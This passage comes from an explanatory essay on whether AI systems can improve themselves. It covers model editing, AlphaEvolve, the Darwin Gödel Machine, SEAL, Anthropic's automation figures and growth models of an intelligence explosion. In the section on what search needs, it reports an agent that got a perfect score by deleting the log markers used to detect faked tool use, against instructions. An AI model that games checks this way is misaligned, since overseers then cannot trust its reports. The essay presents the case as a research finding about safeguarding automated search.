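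Schmidhuber's design could use this practice, since it lets the machine enter observed facts into a proof. He includes this option because running a program is sometimes the fastest way to find out what it does, which is also Wolfram's point about irreducible processes. A Gödel machine could test a changed network on 10,000 sample tasks, enter the results and prove that the change will probably help, provided that it has an axiom that future tasks will resemble the sample. But then the evidence comes from the test, and the proof adds only some statistics. The more recent Darwin Gödel Machine drops the proofs and relies on tests.

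### Legg's limits on prediction

Shane Legg argued in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006) that the development of very general learning algorithms must at some point become mainly experimental. He studied predictors, programs that read a sequence of zeros and ones and guess the next digit. A predictor learns a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes for good. Legg allowed the predictors unlimited time, memory and data.

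For every predictor, there is a sequence that it always gets wrong. Running the predictor and writing down the opposite of each guess produces this sequence. For example, if a predictor first guesses 0 and then always repeats the last digit, the sequence is 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on. The program that writes the sequence needs only the predictor and a short instruction to reverse its guesses, so the sequence is hardly more complex than the predictor. A predictor with a complexity of 1,000 bits therefore fails on some sequence with a complexity of about 1,000 bits. So a predictor that can learn every sequence with a complexity of up to n bits must have a complexity of about n bits or more. Legg also proved that slightly more than n bits is enough.

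His other main theorem says that any consistent formal system has a limit m beyond which predictors with this ability exist, but the system can't prove that any particular predictor has it. The argument resembles Chaitin's. If such proofs existed for very large n, a short program could search for one and print the predictor it describes. That predictor would then have a short description, which is impossible because it needs one of about n bits. Legg puts m at around 1,000 bits for reasonable choices of system, which is about 125 characters of text.

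These results support step 3 less than they seem to. The sequences that force a predictor to be complex are practically impossible to compute. Legg proved that one short predictor can learn every sequence for which some program eventually takes fewer than 2^n steps to reach the n-th digit. For the hundredth digit, that allows about 10^30 steps. Hardly anything an AI system needs to predict could be as hard to compute as the sequences this excludes.

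The short predictor would be useless in practice, however, because to guess each digit it runs every program up to a certain length, which soon takes far too long. Its existence doesn't show that a short predictor can also be fast, and the restated version of step 2 is about predictors that are both short and fast. Legg thought a more realistic theory would have to restrict both the sequences and the predictors, and perhaps consider how quickly a predictor learns. He called this a much more difficult problem and left it open.

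Legg's theorems also concern predictors that can learn every sequence up to some complexity, but a useful system doesn't need to learn them all. A program that always guesses 0 can learn a sequence that starts with a billion random digits and continues with zeros forever, even though the sequence is far more complex than the program. Legg's theorems don't rule out a Gödel machine proving that its new version is better than the old one, which is all it has to prove. It doesn't need to prove that the new version can learn every sequence with complexity up to 1,000 bits.

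### Can a system build something more complex than itself?

Legg's first theorem would put a ceiling on self-improvement if a system's complexity limited what it could learn and no system could build anything more complex than itself. In his Hixon lecture, von Neumann gave evidence against the second premise: animals and plants reproduce without becoming simpler, and over long periods evolution has made organisms more complex. People tend to assume that "complication" falls when one machine builds another, because the builder must contain a full description of the product as well as the equipment to carry it out.

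To resolve the conflict, von Neumann described a machine that reproduces itself. It floats among a large supply of spare parts and has three components:

- A builds whatever machine an instruction describes.
- B copies any instruction.
- C controls the other two. It has A build the machine that the instruction describes, has B copy the instruction, puts the copy into the new machine and releases it.

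Von Neumann called the three components together D. If someone writes an instruction that describes D and inserts it into D, D will build another D and give it a copy of the instruction. The instruction describes only D and doesn't have to describe itself, so this isn't circular. If the instruction describes D and some other machine, F, each copy will build both. A random change to the description of F alters what the machine produces but doesn't stop it from reproducing, much like a harmless mutation in a gene. Von Neumann concluded that machines below some minimum level of complication tend to build simpler ones, but that machines above it can build others as complicated as themselves or more so.

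A more complicated product needs a longer instruction, so the construction doesn't create complexity from nothing. In evolution, the instructions come from random mutation and selection. A self-improving AI could get them from data, experiments or random changes. It wouldn't need to understand all of them, because B copies instructions without interpreting them.

The intuition is partly right if complexity means Kolmogorov complexity. A deterministic program without outside input can't reach a state much more complex than itself, for the same reason that a training run limits the complexity of the weights it produces. Some people concluded from this that a closed system can't become more intelligent. Yudkowsky (2008) accepted the mathematics in *Complexity and Intelligence* but rejected the conclusion.

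The argument Yudkowsky was answering uses the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given program will ever stop. A solver that is right about every program up to a certain length must have a complexity of about that length. This theorem sets an upper limit on what a system of a given complexity can do, but most systems come nowhere near that limit, so a more complex system cannot necessarily solve more problems. Yudkowsky notes that a system could become more complex by storing many random bits, without getting any better at mathematics.

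He also imagines a 400-bit program that, with unlimited memory and time, simulates a universe in which civilisations arise and study mathematics for trillions of years. The simulated universe is simpler than one human brain by Kolmogorov's measure, but its inhabitants could solve far harder problems than a person can. Low complexity is therefore compatible with great ability. But no real computer could run the program, so the example is not evidence of how quickly a real system could improve.

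AlphaZero is a more modest example that has been built. It needed a great deal of computation to surpass the champion chess program, but no knowledge of chess beyond the rules.

A closed system lacks information about its surroundings. Yudkowsky says that looking at the stars can tell a mind where it is in the universe but is unlikely to teach it mathematics it couldn't have worked out alone. This matches the distinction between facts and procedures. He agrees that a closed system's mathematical ability has some limit, but he places that limit at the level of an unimaginably large civilisation.

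### Studying a stored copy

A system could study a stored copy of itself one part at a time and take notes, without holding a complete model of itself in working memory. A hundred billion weights at 16 bits each take up 200 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary disk. The system could also divide the work among many running copies, much as a team of engineers can understand an airliner that no member understands completely. These methods address a related claim, that nothing can understand a system as complex as itself because a complete model of that system would fill its memory.

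A stored copy is also easier to study than a running system. Schmidhuber noticed that a program can't reliably read certain rapidly changing parts of its own memory, because reading changes them. The weights of a stored copy stay the same while someone studies them.

Studying one part at a time works less well if the parts depend strongly on each other. Von Neumann described a similar problem with early computers. Engineers found a fault by repeatedly dividing the machine into parts and testing which part contained it. This was quick with one fault but "increasingly hopeless" with several. If a network chooses experiments badly because thousands of weights are each slightly wrong, there may be no single part that a system could identify as the cause.

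### What Yudkowsky expected from source code

In his 2002 paper on seed AI, Yudkowsky expected an AI to benefit greatly from being able to read and change its own code. He compared a human programmer to a blind painter who has to place one pixel at a time, because evolution gave people no sense for perceiving code. Programmers could give an AI such a sense, so that it perceived a program's structure as directly as people see shapes. He thought it might then become a better programmer than people before it matched them in general intelligence. An AI could also examine its own thinking in more detail than people can, since they can reflect on their thoughts but can't observe their individual neurons.

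Yudkowsky expected a slow start. At first, the AI would improve small parts of itself whose performance it could measure in ways the programmers had clearly defined, and the programmers would do most of the work. Later, but while still limited, it would find improvements by something like a search through possible changes, and each gain would take a multiple of the computing power used for the last. If that power doubled each time, for example, the eleventh gain would take 1,024 times as much as the first. To get past this stage, the AI would have to make improvements that also made it better at finding improvements. Yudkowsky said that nobody knew how intelligent an AI had to be for this to continue without human help, or how fast it would then progress.

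He thought a seed AI was achievable mainly because people would already have done the same kind of work. If people can write the code for an AI as intelligent as they are, he argued, it would be "biological chauvinism" to say that the AI could never improve that code. This argument is strong for training procedures, which people write and improve, but much weaker for weights, because people have not learned to make a large network more capable by rewriting its weights. An AI that only matched human researchers would still have to solve this problem.

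### Rewriting single facts

People have learned to make smaller changes to weights. One well-known method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), changes a single fact. *Towards Transparent AI* (2025), a survey, describes how Meng and colleagues developed it. They intervened in a model's activity to see which parts it needed to recall a fact, and found that the feed-forward layers in the middle of the model were especially important.

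Suppose that a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". The researchers first disrupt the model's representation of the words "Eiffel Tower" so that it no longer gives this answer. They then restore the original activity in one place at a time to see where doing so brings "Paris" back. In the layer they choose, the tower produces an input pattern k, and the layer's weights W turn it into the output Wk. To make the model answer "Rome", they work out an output v that leads to "Rome" and change the weights so that k produces v. The simplest way is

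new W = W + (v − Wk)kᵀ / (kᵀk).

The added part replaces the old output for k with v. ROME uses a refined version designed to change the outputs for other inputs as little as possible.

Superposition makes it hard to change a layer's output for one input without changing its outputs for others. In the earlier example, two numbers represented three concepts, with A as (1, 0), B as (−0.5, 0.87) and C as (−0.5, −0.87). If an edit using this formula raises the layer's output for A by 1, the outputs for B and C each fall by 0.5. A different edit could spare B, but C would then fall by 1, because the three patterns add up to zero and so the changes in their outputs must too. A large model has many more dimensions in which to separate concepts, but the side effects of many edits can accumulate.

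*The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) lists four standard tests of an edit. The model should give the new answer, also give it when the question is reworded, leave unrelated facts unchanged, and use the new fact in its reasoning, for example by saying that the tower is in Italy. Researchers usually run these tests in simplified settings. The paper tested leading methods in more realistic settings and found that they had limited practical effectiveness.

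Editing many facts can also damage a model's unrelated abilities. *Latent Knowledge Scalpel* (2025) reports that two methods, MEMIT and AlphaEdit, made models substantially worse at mathematics and two language tasks when they changed thousands of facts at once. *ManiEdit* (2026) reports applying up to 500 edits, one after another, to a model with 7 billion weights. The model's accuracy on three language tests fell to nearly zero after 100 edits with two existing methods, and after 500 with a third.

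The new methods these papers introduce did much better. Models kept nearly all their general abilities after 10,000 edits with *Latent Knowledge Scalpel* and after 500 with *ManiEdit*. *FisherEdit* (2026) reports a model's perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words it is choosing between at each point. Perplexity rose 2.6%, from 10.826 after 200 edits to 11.110 after 1,000, though this comparison leaves out any damage done by the first 200.

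In each case, a method's developers compared it with its rivals, so independent tests would be better evidence. AlphaEdit was meant to protect a model's other knowledge, but it did badly in two of these comparisons. But even older methods don't always cause severe damage. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) adapted MEMIT to two models that fill in hidden words instead of writing from left to right. After editing, one model's average score on six general tests stayed within 0.5 percentage points of its unedited score, and the other's stayed within 1.8.

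Editing a fact is an analytic improvement, because the editor uses what is known about where the model stores the fact to decide what to change. Step 3 is therefore false if it means that analysing weights can't lead to any useful change. But the improvements are small. At 2 bits per weight, a model with 7 billion weights could hold about 14 billion bits of knowledge. If each fact takes 10 bits, 10,000 edits replace less than a hundred-thousandth of that. A system that can look facts up has little need for such edits, and they don't make it better at research.

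### Adding, averaging and steering

Other methods change a model's skills or style instead of single facts. Developers often fine-tune a finished model, which means training it further on a particular task. They can then subtract the original weights from the fine-tuned ones and add the difference to another copy of the original model. Suppose a weight of 0.50 becomes 0.56 in a copy trained on mathematics and 0.47 in a copy trained on code. The differences are +0.06 and −0.03, and adding both to the original gives 0.53. Doing this for every weight may produce a model with both skills without further training.

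Merging is similar but averages the weights of two or more models. It can fail completely if the models have arranged their units differently. Here are two versions of the small network that removes minus signs:

| Network | Input weights | Output weights | Output for −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First version | 1, −1 | 1, 1 | 2 |
| Same units in the opposite order | −1, 1 | 1, 1 | 2 |
| Average of the two | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 0 |

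The averaged network outputs zero for every input. If the units match, averaging the trained weights of −1.19 and 0.84 with the hand-set values of −1 and 1 gives −1.095 and 0.92, and the resulting network is wrong by less than 1%. For this reason, developers usually merge models fine-tuned from the same original.

Neither method depends on understanding the weights. Developers test whether two differences interfere when added together, and they try several amounts of each to decide how much to add. This is improvement by search, although each trial takes far less computing than a training run.

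Steering changes a model's activity while it runs, without changing its weights. To make a model more polite, for example, researchers can record its average activity on polite text, subtract its average activity on rude text, and add the difference to its activity whenever it writes. Replacing the Texas features with California features, which made Claude 3.5 Haiku answer "Sacramento", was a similar intervention. Steering is easy to undo, but it can have side effects for the same reason as weight editing. In the example with three concepts, adding the pattern for A while B is present halves the network's reading of B.

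Steering can bring out an ability that a model has but doesn't use reliably. It is less promising for creating new abilities. The California features led to "Sacramento" only because the model had already learned the capital of California.

### Gains in ability from understanding

The clearest measured gains from understanding a network come from very small networks, such as the modular addition network with its noise removed and ARC's hand-built network for finding the second-largest number. In both cases, the researchers already knew a perfect algorithm for the task.

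For language models, the evidence is more tentative. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) surveys models trained to work through problems at length, partly through rewards for successful attempts. It reports "initial success" in using a model's internal activity to guide this training. One approach uses the model's attention layers to adjust the rewards. Here, analysis helps people design the training procedure, but the training still has to find the weights. According to the survey, researchers have yet to use such findings systematically to improve training algorithms.

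Most of the interest in these methods comes from people who want to make models safer. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) examine knowledge editing, steering and monitoring for this purpose in *Understanding AI from the Inside*. They call the difference between what models can do and what people know about how they do it the "interpretability gap", and warn that it may widen as models grow. If it does, a system that improves through training could become harder to improve through analysis, unless its ability to analyse networks grows just as quickly.

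One response would be to build networks that are easier to analyse. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) suggests that this could be more practical than explaining ordinary networks after training, if it doesn't reduce their abilities too much. At present, *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) reports, models designed to be interpretable typically do worse than ordinary ones on large, complex tasks. A system that redesigned itself along the lines of Gao and colleagues' sparse models would need at least a hundred times as much computation, and analytic improvements would have to offset that increase before it gained anything. No analytic improvement to a language model has yet come close to that.

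## Self-improvement by search and retraining

Language models get almost all of their abilities from gradient descent, which improves weights without any account of what they do.

### Following the slope

In the small network that learned to remove minus signs, the loss started at 1 and the two slopes that mattered were −4 and +2. For small moves, the change in the loss is roughly the sum of each weight's slope times the distance it moves. Each weight moves against its slope, by the slope times the step size η, so the first round should lower the loss by about

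η × (4² + 2²) = 20η.

Squares are never negative, so a small enough step lowers the loss unless every slope is zero. This reasoning holds for four weights or a hundred billion, whatever the network computes.

The prediction is only good close to the starting point, as the first round of training shows:

| Step size | Predicted loss | Actual loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 0.05 | 0 | 0.21 |
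| 0.1 | −1 | 0.026 |
| 0.5 | −9 | 64 |

A squared error can't be negative, so the last two predictions are impossible. With a step size of 0.5, both weights move much too far and the network outputs 10 instead of 2. Gradient descent therefore takes many small steps and recalculates the slopes after each one.

Finding the slopes takes little computation. Nudging each weight separately would require running a billion-weight network about a billion times. The standard method, backpropagation, works backwards from the error and finds all the slopes at once, for about twice the computation of a single run. This makes gradient descent much faster than blind trial and error.

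A defender of step 4 could reply that gradient descent is not self-improvement, because people run it. To improve itself by gradient descent, a trained network has to change something about its own training.

### The code around the weights

The table contains an example of such a change. After one round, the loss with a step size of 0.1 is about an eighth of the loss with 0.05. Someone can find this by trying four values, without looking at any weights. The step size is one number in the training code. A large model needs much more training code than a small one, mostly to spread the work over thousands of chips, but the code is still readable.

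In 2023, users of LessWrong debated whether recursive self-improvement was still relevant now that the leading AI systems were large trained networks. The contributor who started the debate thought it was largely irrelevant. Yudkowsky's seed AI would read its own code and fix the flaws it found, but a trained network lacks the clean division into parts that this requires. The contributor expected AI systems to help train their successors, but thought the cost of training each one would keep the process slow. The contributor therefore thought that people who had predicted an intelligence explosion because of seed AI should have become less confident, and complained that many had not.

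One reply compared the weights to compiled code, the machine instructions generated from a program. Programmers usually change the source and compile it again rather than edit the compiled code. A network's source is the code that defines its architecture, collects its data, trains it and puts it to use, and an AI could improve any part of that code. The comparison answers the point about unreadable weights well, but it makes retraining sound too easy. Compiling a program usually takes minutes and preserves what the programmer wrote, while training a large model can take months, and researchers often can't foresee the result.

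The contributor answered that better code would gain little, because each further gain in intelligence needs a larger increase in computing power. Others pointed out that people learn from far less data and use far less energy than networks do, so learning methods much better than current ones must be possible, and that evolution found one blindly. This is good evidence that there is room for improvement, but poor evidence that search finds improvements quickly, since evolution took hundreds of millions of years.

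Participants also disagreed about editing weights directly. One thought AI systems might learn to predict the effects of edits, as they had learned to predict how proteins fold. The contributor doubted that anything could find the right edits without doing the calculations that training does. Someone else thought such predictions might be possible, but that ordinary training would probably achieve the same result with less computation.

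One participant expected convincing evidence of recursive self-improvement before 2026. Whether it arrived depends on the definition. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, notes that everyone uses the term for feedback from a model's abilities to the improvement of models. Some people count any such feedback, while others require it to reach a certain strength. By the looser definition, several systems from 2025 qualify:

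| System | What changed | What stayed fixed | How it scored candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve | Code for a chosen problem | The language models' weights, the search procedure and the test | Ran the code and measured the result |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The system's own program code | The language models' weights and the rule for choosing which version to modify | Share of programming tasks solved |
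| SEAL | The model's weights, using training text that the model wrote | The fine-tuning method and the test questions | Answers given after training |

### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve improves programs that a computer can test automatically. As Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes it, the system repeats four steps:

1. It selects earlier programs from a database and puts them into a prompt.
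2. Google's Gemini language models suggest changes to the code. A fast model supplies many ideas, and a more capable one supplies fewer but better ones.
3. An evaluator runs each new program and scores it.
4. The programs and scores go into the database, where an evolutionary algorithm decides which programs to use in later prompts.

Gemini's weights stay the same throughout. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) applies the same approach to a mathematical problem and contrasts it with TTT-Discover, which adapts a model's weights to the problem at hand.

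One of AlphaEvolve's tasks was to speed up a kernel used to train Gemini. A kernel is a small program that chips run repeatedly. AlphaEvolve found a better way to divide a large matrix multiplication into smaller ones, which made the kernel 23% faster and reduced Gemini's training time by 1%. These figures imply that the kernel had taken up only about 5% of the training time, so even an infinitely fast version could have saved no more than that. Because AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini, it slightly reduced the time needed to train its successors, but this change did not make them more capable.

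Google DeepMind reports that a scheduling rule found by AlphaEvolve recovers on average 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources. The rule is simple enough for engineers to read and debug. A search can therefore produce something people understand, even when the models that generated it are opaque.

*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025), the system's white paper, describes a result that is easier for outsiders to check. AlphaEvolve developed a search program that found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications. The schoolbook method takes 64, and the best previous method for this case, from 1969, took 49.

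A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reported that engineers regularly used the system to help design Google's next AI chips. It also reported that the payments company Klarna had used it to double the training speed of one of its largest models while improving the model's quality. Google sells AlphaEvolve to businesses and chose which successes to report, but these examples show that the method works on code that specialists had already tried to make fast.

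Researchers have also used AlphaEvolve to rewrite learning algorithms, which is closer to changing how a network learns than to making the same training run faster. *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) starts from standard methods for learning to play games against opponents. A language model edits the code and can assess whether an edit makes sense, but the evaluator scores the edited method by running it on a set of test games. The score depends on how much a perfect opponent could gain against the strategy that the method learned.

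In all this work, people designed the search procedure. *AgentDiscover* (2026) instead lets an AI agent decide which earlier attempts to build on and what to try next. An agent here is a language model that can act through software, for example by editing files and running programs. A separate verifier still scores the results.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine, which replaces the Gödel machine's proofs with tests, searches for improvements to its own code. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) started with a simple coding agent that had two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files. The agent could rewrite these tools, its instructions and the way it organised its work. The language models inside it were frozen, and it couldn't change the procedure that chose which version to modify next.

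That procedure keeps an archive of earlier agents, including mediocre ones. *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (2026), which reanalyses the logs, gives the rule for choosing a parent. An agent that solves a share s of its tasks and already has c children is chosen with a probability proportional to

σ(10(s − 0.5)) / (1 + c), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

An agent that solves half its tasks and has no children gets 0.5. With nine children it gets 0.05, about the same as an agent with no children that solves 20%. The rule gives weak agents a chance once the system has explored the strong ones. This was useful because the best agent's line of descent included two versions that did worse than their parents.

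On Polyglot, a set of programming tasks in several languages, a language model reads the log of a task that the parent agent failed and proposes a general improvement. The parent then edits its own code to make it. The new agent first attempts ten tasks, and the system tests it on more only if it does well enough, which limits the computing power used on bad ideas.

After 80 rounds, the share of tasks solved on SWE-bench, a collection of faults in real software, had risen from 20.0% to 50.0%. Useful changes included viewing a file by lines instead of all at once, and making several attempts at a task and having another model choose the best. A programmer would find these changes easy to understand. They also improved results with other language models not used during the search. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original agent solved 19.0% of the tasks and the improved agent 59.5%.

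Zhang and colleagues also tested a version in which the original agent made all the edits. It improved at first, but its gains soon tapered off. This suggests that the agents in the full system became better at modifying themselves as well as at solving tasks. But the released logs contain only one run of each version on each set of tasks, so some of the difference could be luck.

Later systems try to measure more directly an agent's ability to improve, since an agent may solve many tasks but produce poor successors. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which judges an agent by its clade, meaning the agent and its descendants. The survey also covers Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools while working on a task.

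Zhang and colleagues think their approach could extend to rewriting the code that trains the language model, but they left this for future work because of the computation required.

### SEAL

SEAL, short for self-adapting language models, which researchers at MIT published in June 2025, does change weights. In one experiment, a model with 7 billion weights read a passage and wrote notes on what followed from it. The researchers then used ordinary fine-tuning to train a copy on the notes, and tested the copy with questions about the passage without showing it the passage. They used the notes that led to better answers as examples to teach the model to write better notes.

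After two rounds of this, the model answered 47.0% of the questions correctly, compared with 33.5% when it trained on the passages themselves. It had found better training material for itself, and fine-tuning then adjusted the weights without anyone, including the model, knowing which ones should change.

The method has some of the drawbacks of editing facts by hand. As the model learned one passage after another, it got worse at answering questions about the earlier ones. The method also needed questions with known answers, so the model could not have used it to learn something that nobody knew how to test.

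### Figures from Anthropic

AI companies also use their models to speed up their own research, though outsiders can't check most of the figures on this. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, describes a test the company gives each new version of Claude. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing fixed correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

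Anthropic warns that these results depend on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, so they are not speed-ups of real training. Engineers have already optimised the code that trains large models, which is why a 1% saving on Gemini was worth announcing. The figures are better evidence of Claude's large improvement at this kind of search than of a 52-fold speed-up in training.

Anthropic also says Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its codebase in May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025. The typical engineer now adds eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Neither figure measures how useful the code is, and Anthropic thinks the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In March 2026, 130 of its research staff estimated how their output with Mythos Preview compared with what they would produce without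 AI. The median estimate was about four times as much, and Anthropic believes the true figure was somewhat lower.

In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. People still supervise this work. Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of it Claude led.

Claude does not need to understand its own weights to achieve any of these figures. Claude improves code and runs experiments, and gradient descent produces the weights of the next model.

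### What search needs

Search can replace understanding only if a score reliably separates better candidates from worse ones. Suppose 80 agents are equally good, and each has a 40% chance of solving any given task. If each attempts 60 tasks, the luckiest will typically solve about 55%, which would look like a large improvement where there was none. More tests reduce this error. If the lucky agent then solved 40% of 140 new tasks, its overall score would fall to about 45%.

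Luck of this kind can't explain most of the Darwin Gödel Machine's improvement, but it may have inflated the results. The score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 Polyglot tasks used during the search, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full set. The original agent did about equally well on both, so the 50 tasks were probably not much easier, and the later gap probably arose because the search had partly selected agents that happened to suit them.

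Each trial also has to take little time and money. The Darwin Gödel Machine's run on SWE-bench took about two weeks, although each trial only involved changing and testing an agent's code. In *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026), a trial took about five hours on a single graphics processor, so 100 processors could have run nearly 500 trials a day. But one participant in the LessWrong debate estimated that training a serious candidate for a general AI would cost more than $2 million, and that a search would need several thousand candidates. At that price, 3,000 candidates would cost more than $6 billion.

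Researchers can reduce the cost by testing ideas on small models, as they do with scaling laws, but the results may not carry over to large ones. Anthropic had a group of Claude agents work on using a weak model to supervise the training of a stronger one. A score of 0% meant doing no better than the weak model, and 100% meant doing as well as training on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in a week. The agents reached 97%, after 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing, but their method did not transfer cleanly to models as large as those Anthropic sells.

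A search needs protection against candidates that raise the score without doing what the score is meant to measure. If the only test of a program that removes minus signs is −2, a program that always prints 2 gets full marks. Zhang and colleagues saw a less obvious case when they used the Darwin Gödel Machine to try to stop agents from falsely claiming to have used their tools. The scoring program used special markers in the logs to distinguish real tool use from invented tool use. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers, despite instructions not to change them. This kept the scoring program from detecting false claims but didn't solve the problem. A rule that favours high-scoring parents would then spread this trick to later agents.

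The researchers found the trick because they could read the code. A similar trick inside a network's weights would be much harder to find, so opaque weights can still be a problem even when the search doesn't need to read them.

A separate check that the search can't alter is often the best defence. In the matrix multiplication study, AlphaEvolve tried to minimise a calculated number, so it could have favoured programs whose rounding errors made the number look smaller. The researchers therefore recalculated the final result with exact fractions. Google also requires AlphaEvolve's changes to chip designs to pass a check that the circuit still works.

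Mathematics and computer code allow such checks, but choosing a promising research question doesn't, and Anthropic says Claude still lags well behind people in choosing goals. Anthropic's researchers tried to measure part of this ability using 129 moments when someone had taken a research session in an unhelpful direction. Claude models suggested a next step, and another Claude model, which was shown how the session had turned out, compared each suggestion with the person's choice. It rated Mythos Preview's suggestion better 64% of the time. On 127 other occasions, when the person's next step was already good, it rated the models' suggestions better only about 20% of the time. A search that used these ratings as its score would favour whatever the judging model rates highly, even where those ratings are wrong.

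## How fast improvement without understanding can go

A system that improves by search has to wait for its trials to finish. It may think of a promising change in seconds, but testing that change on a large network can take days or months, and thinking faster doesn't speed up the chips that run the test.

### When only the thinking speeds up

Suppose one round of research takes ten days. Researchers spend seven of them choosing a change, writing code and interpreting results, and the experiment runs for the other three. If AI does the researchers' work s times as fast, the round takes 3 + 7/s days.

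| Speed of the researchers' part | Length of a round | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 6.5 days | 1.5 |
| 10 times | 3.7 days | 2.7 |
| 100 times | 3.07 days | 3.26 |
| Infinite | 3 days | 3.33 |

If experiments take up 30% of the time and nobody can shorten them, even infinitely fast thinking makes research only 3.3 times as fast. Computer engineers call this kind of limit Amdahl's law. Most of the gain comes early, since thinking ten times as fast already makes research 2.7 times as fast.

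A similar limit applies if some research tasks need people. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) calculates how far research capacity can rise when AI can do a share α of the tasks and has unlimited computing power. The answer is

1 / (1 − α)^(1/(1−σ)),

where σ, which is below 1 here, measures how well extra work on some tasks makes up for a shortage of work on others. If it can't make up for it at all, σ is 0, and automating 70% of the tasks again gives a limit of 3.3. With σ at 0.5, the limit is 11. Much therefore depends on whether researchers can reorganise their work around the slow part.

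A company with more chips can run many experiments at once, test ideas on smaller models, or abandon unpromising runs sooner. A training method that needs half as much computation also halves the computation needed for experiments on models of the same size. Even if research can speed up by at most 3.3 times, a decade's worth could be done in about three years.

### Whether progress speeds up or fades

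The ten-day example leaves out feedback, because it treats the AI's speed as fixed. In the standard model of growth through research, which economists have adapted to AI, each improvement makes the next one harder to find but also makes the AI researchers more productive. For example, doubling the efficiency of the software lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers.

Let d be the factor by which the necessary work grows from one doubling of efficiency to the next. After each doubling, twice as many researchers face d times as much work, so the next doubling takes d/2 times as long. Here are two runs in which the first doubling takes a year:

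| Doubling | Months needed if d = 1.5 | Months needed if d = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 12 | 12 |
| 2nd | 9 | 15 |
| 3rd | 6.8 | 18.8 |
| 4th | 5.1 | 23.4 |
| 5th | 3.8 | 29.3 |
| All five | 36.6 | 98.5 |

If d is below 2, progress accelerates without any more chips or people. If d is above 2, progress continues but keeps slowing down. With d = 1.5, the formula gives infinitely many doublings within 48 months. This is a numerical version of Good's intelligence explosion, although real software would reach some limit to its efficiency first.

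Researchers usually state the threshold as r = 1, where r is the number of times efficiency doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. Here r equals log 2 / log d, which is about 1.7 in the first run and 0.76 in the second.

Davidson and Houlden used a model of this kind in *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025), published by the research organisation Forethought. The model starts when AI systems can do all research on AI software. Progress after that depends on how much these systems speed up research at first, on r, on how far software is from its limits, and on how much less each extra researcher adds when many work in parallel. They thought there was about a 60% chance that more than three years of AI progress would then happen in less than one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten years would. These probabilities are judgements based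 on quantities that nobody has measured well, and their range for r includes values above and below 1.

### How well thinking can replace computing power

The two runs treat researchers as the only input to research. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, added the computing power used for experiments and asked whether progress could explode with a fixed amount of hardware. The answer again depends on σ, which here describes how easily labour and computing power can substitute for each other.

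If σ is above 1, researchers can make up for scarce chips by choosing and designing experiments better, and the threshold is about the same as before. If σ is below 1, adding researchers without adding chips eventually achieves almost nothing. Progress could then explode only if each improvement made further ones so much easier to find that a fixed team of humans could start an explosion by itself. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible.

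The estimate of σ uses data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, when computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If computing power and researchers are good substitutes, the companies should have responded by buying much more computing power per employee, and they did. The estimate is 2.58, which means that when pay doubles relative to the price of computing, companies use about six times as much computing per employee.

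But companies were also training ever larger models, so an experiment near the size of their largest model was becoming more expensive relative to pay. When Whitfill and Wu counted these experiments instead of raw computing power, they estimated σ at −0.10. Negative values are impossible in their economic model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that labour can't replace large experiments at all.

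The data can't show which version is right, because there are only 27 observations, one for each company and year, and the headcounts don't separate researchers from other staff. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume that every company always used a third as much computing power for research as for training. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, estimates that OpenAI used about 90% of its research and development computing in 2024 for experiments and 10% for final training runs, though the two figures may be based on different definitions of research. A wrong ratio would matter little if the true ratio had stayed the same, but Whitfill and Wu warn that their second estimate could be badly wrong if it had changed over time.

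### An estimate of the threshold

A later paper avoids having to choose between the two versions by asking how much research gains, overall, from a better model. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, look for the conditions for a "self-sustaining acceleration", in which AI makes its own progress speed up without any growth in staff or hardware. They measure a model's ability by the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. Their calculation has three parts:

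1. Algorithmic efficiency, meaning how little computing power it takes to train a model of a given ability, has been tripling every year. Research effort has also been tripling. So they assume that tripling the effort triples the efficiency.
2. Tripling the efficiency has the same effect on a model as tripling its training computation, which adds about 7 points to the index.
3. For progress to sustain itself, those 7 points have to triple research effort in turn. Each point therefore has to raise it by about 15%, compounded continuously.

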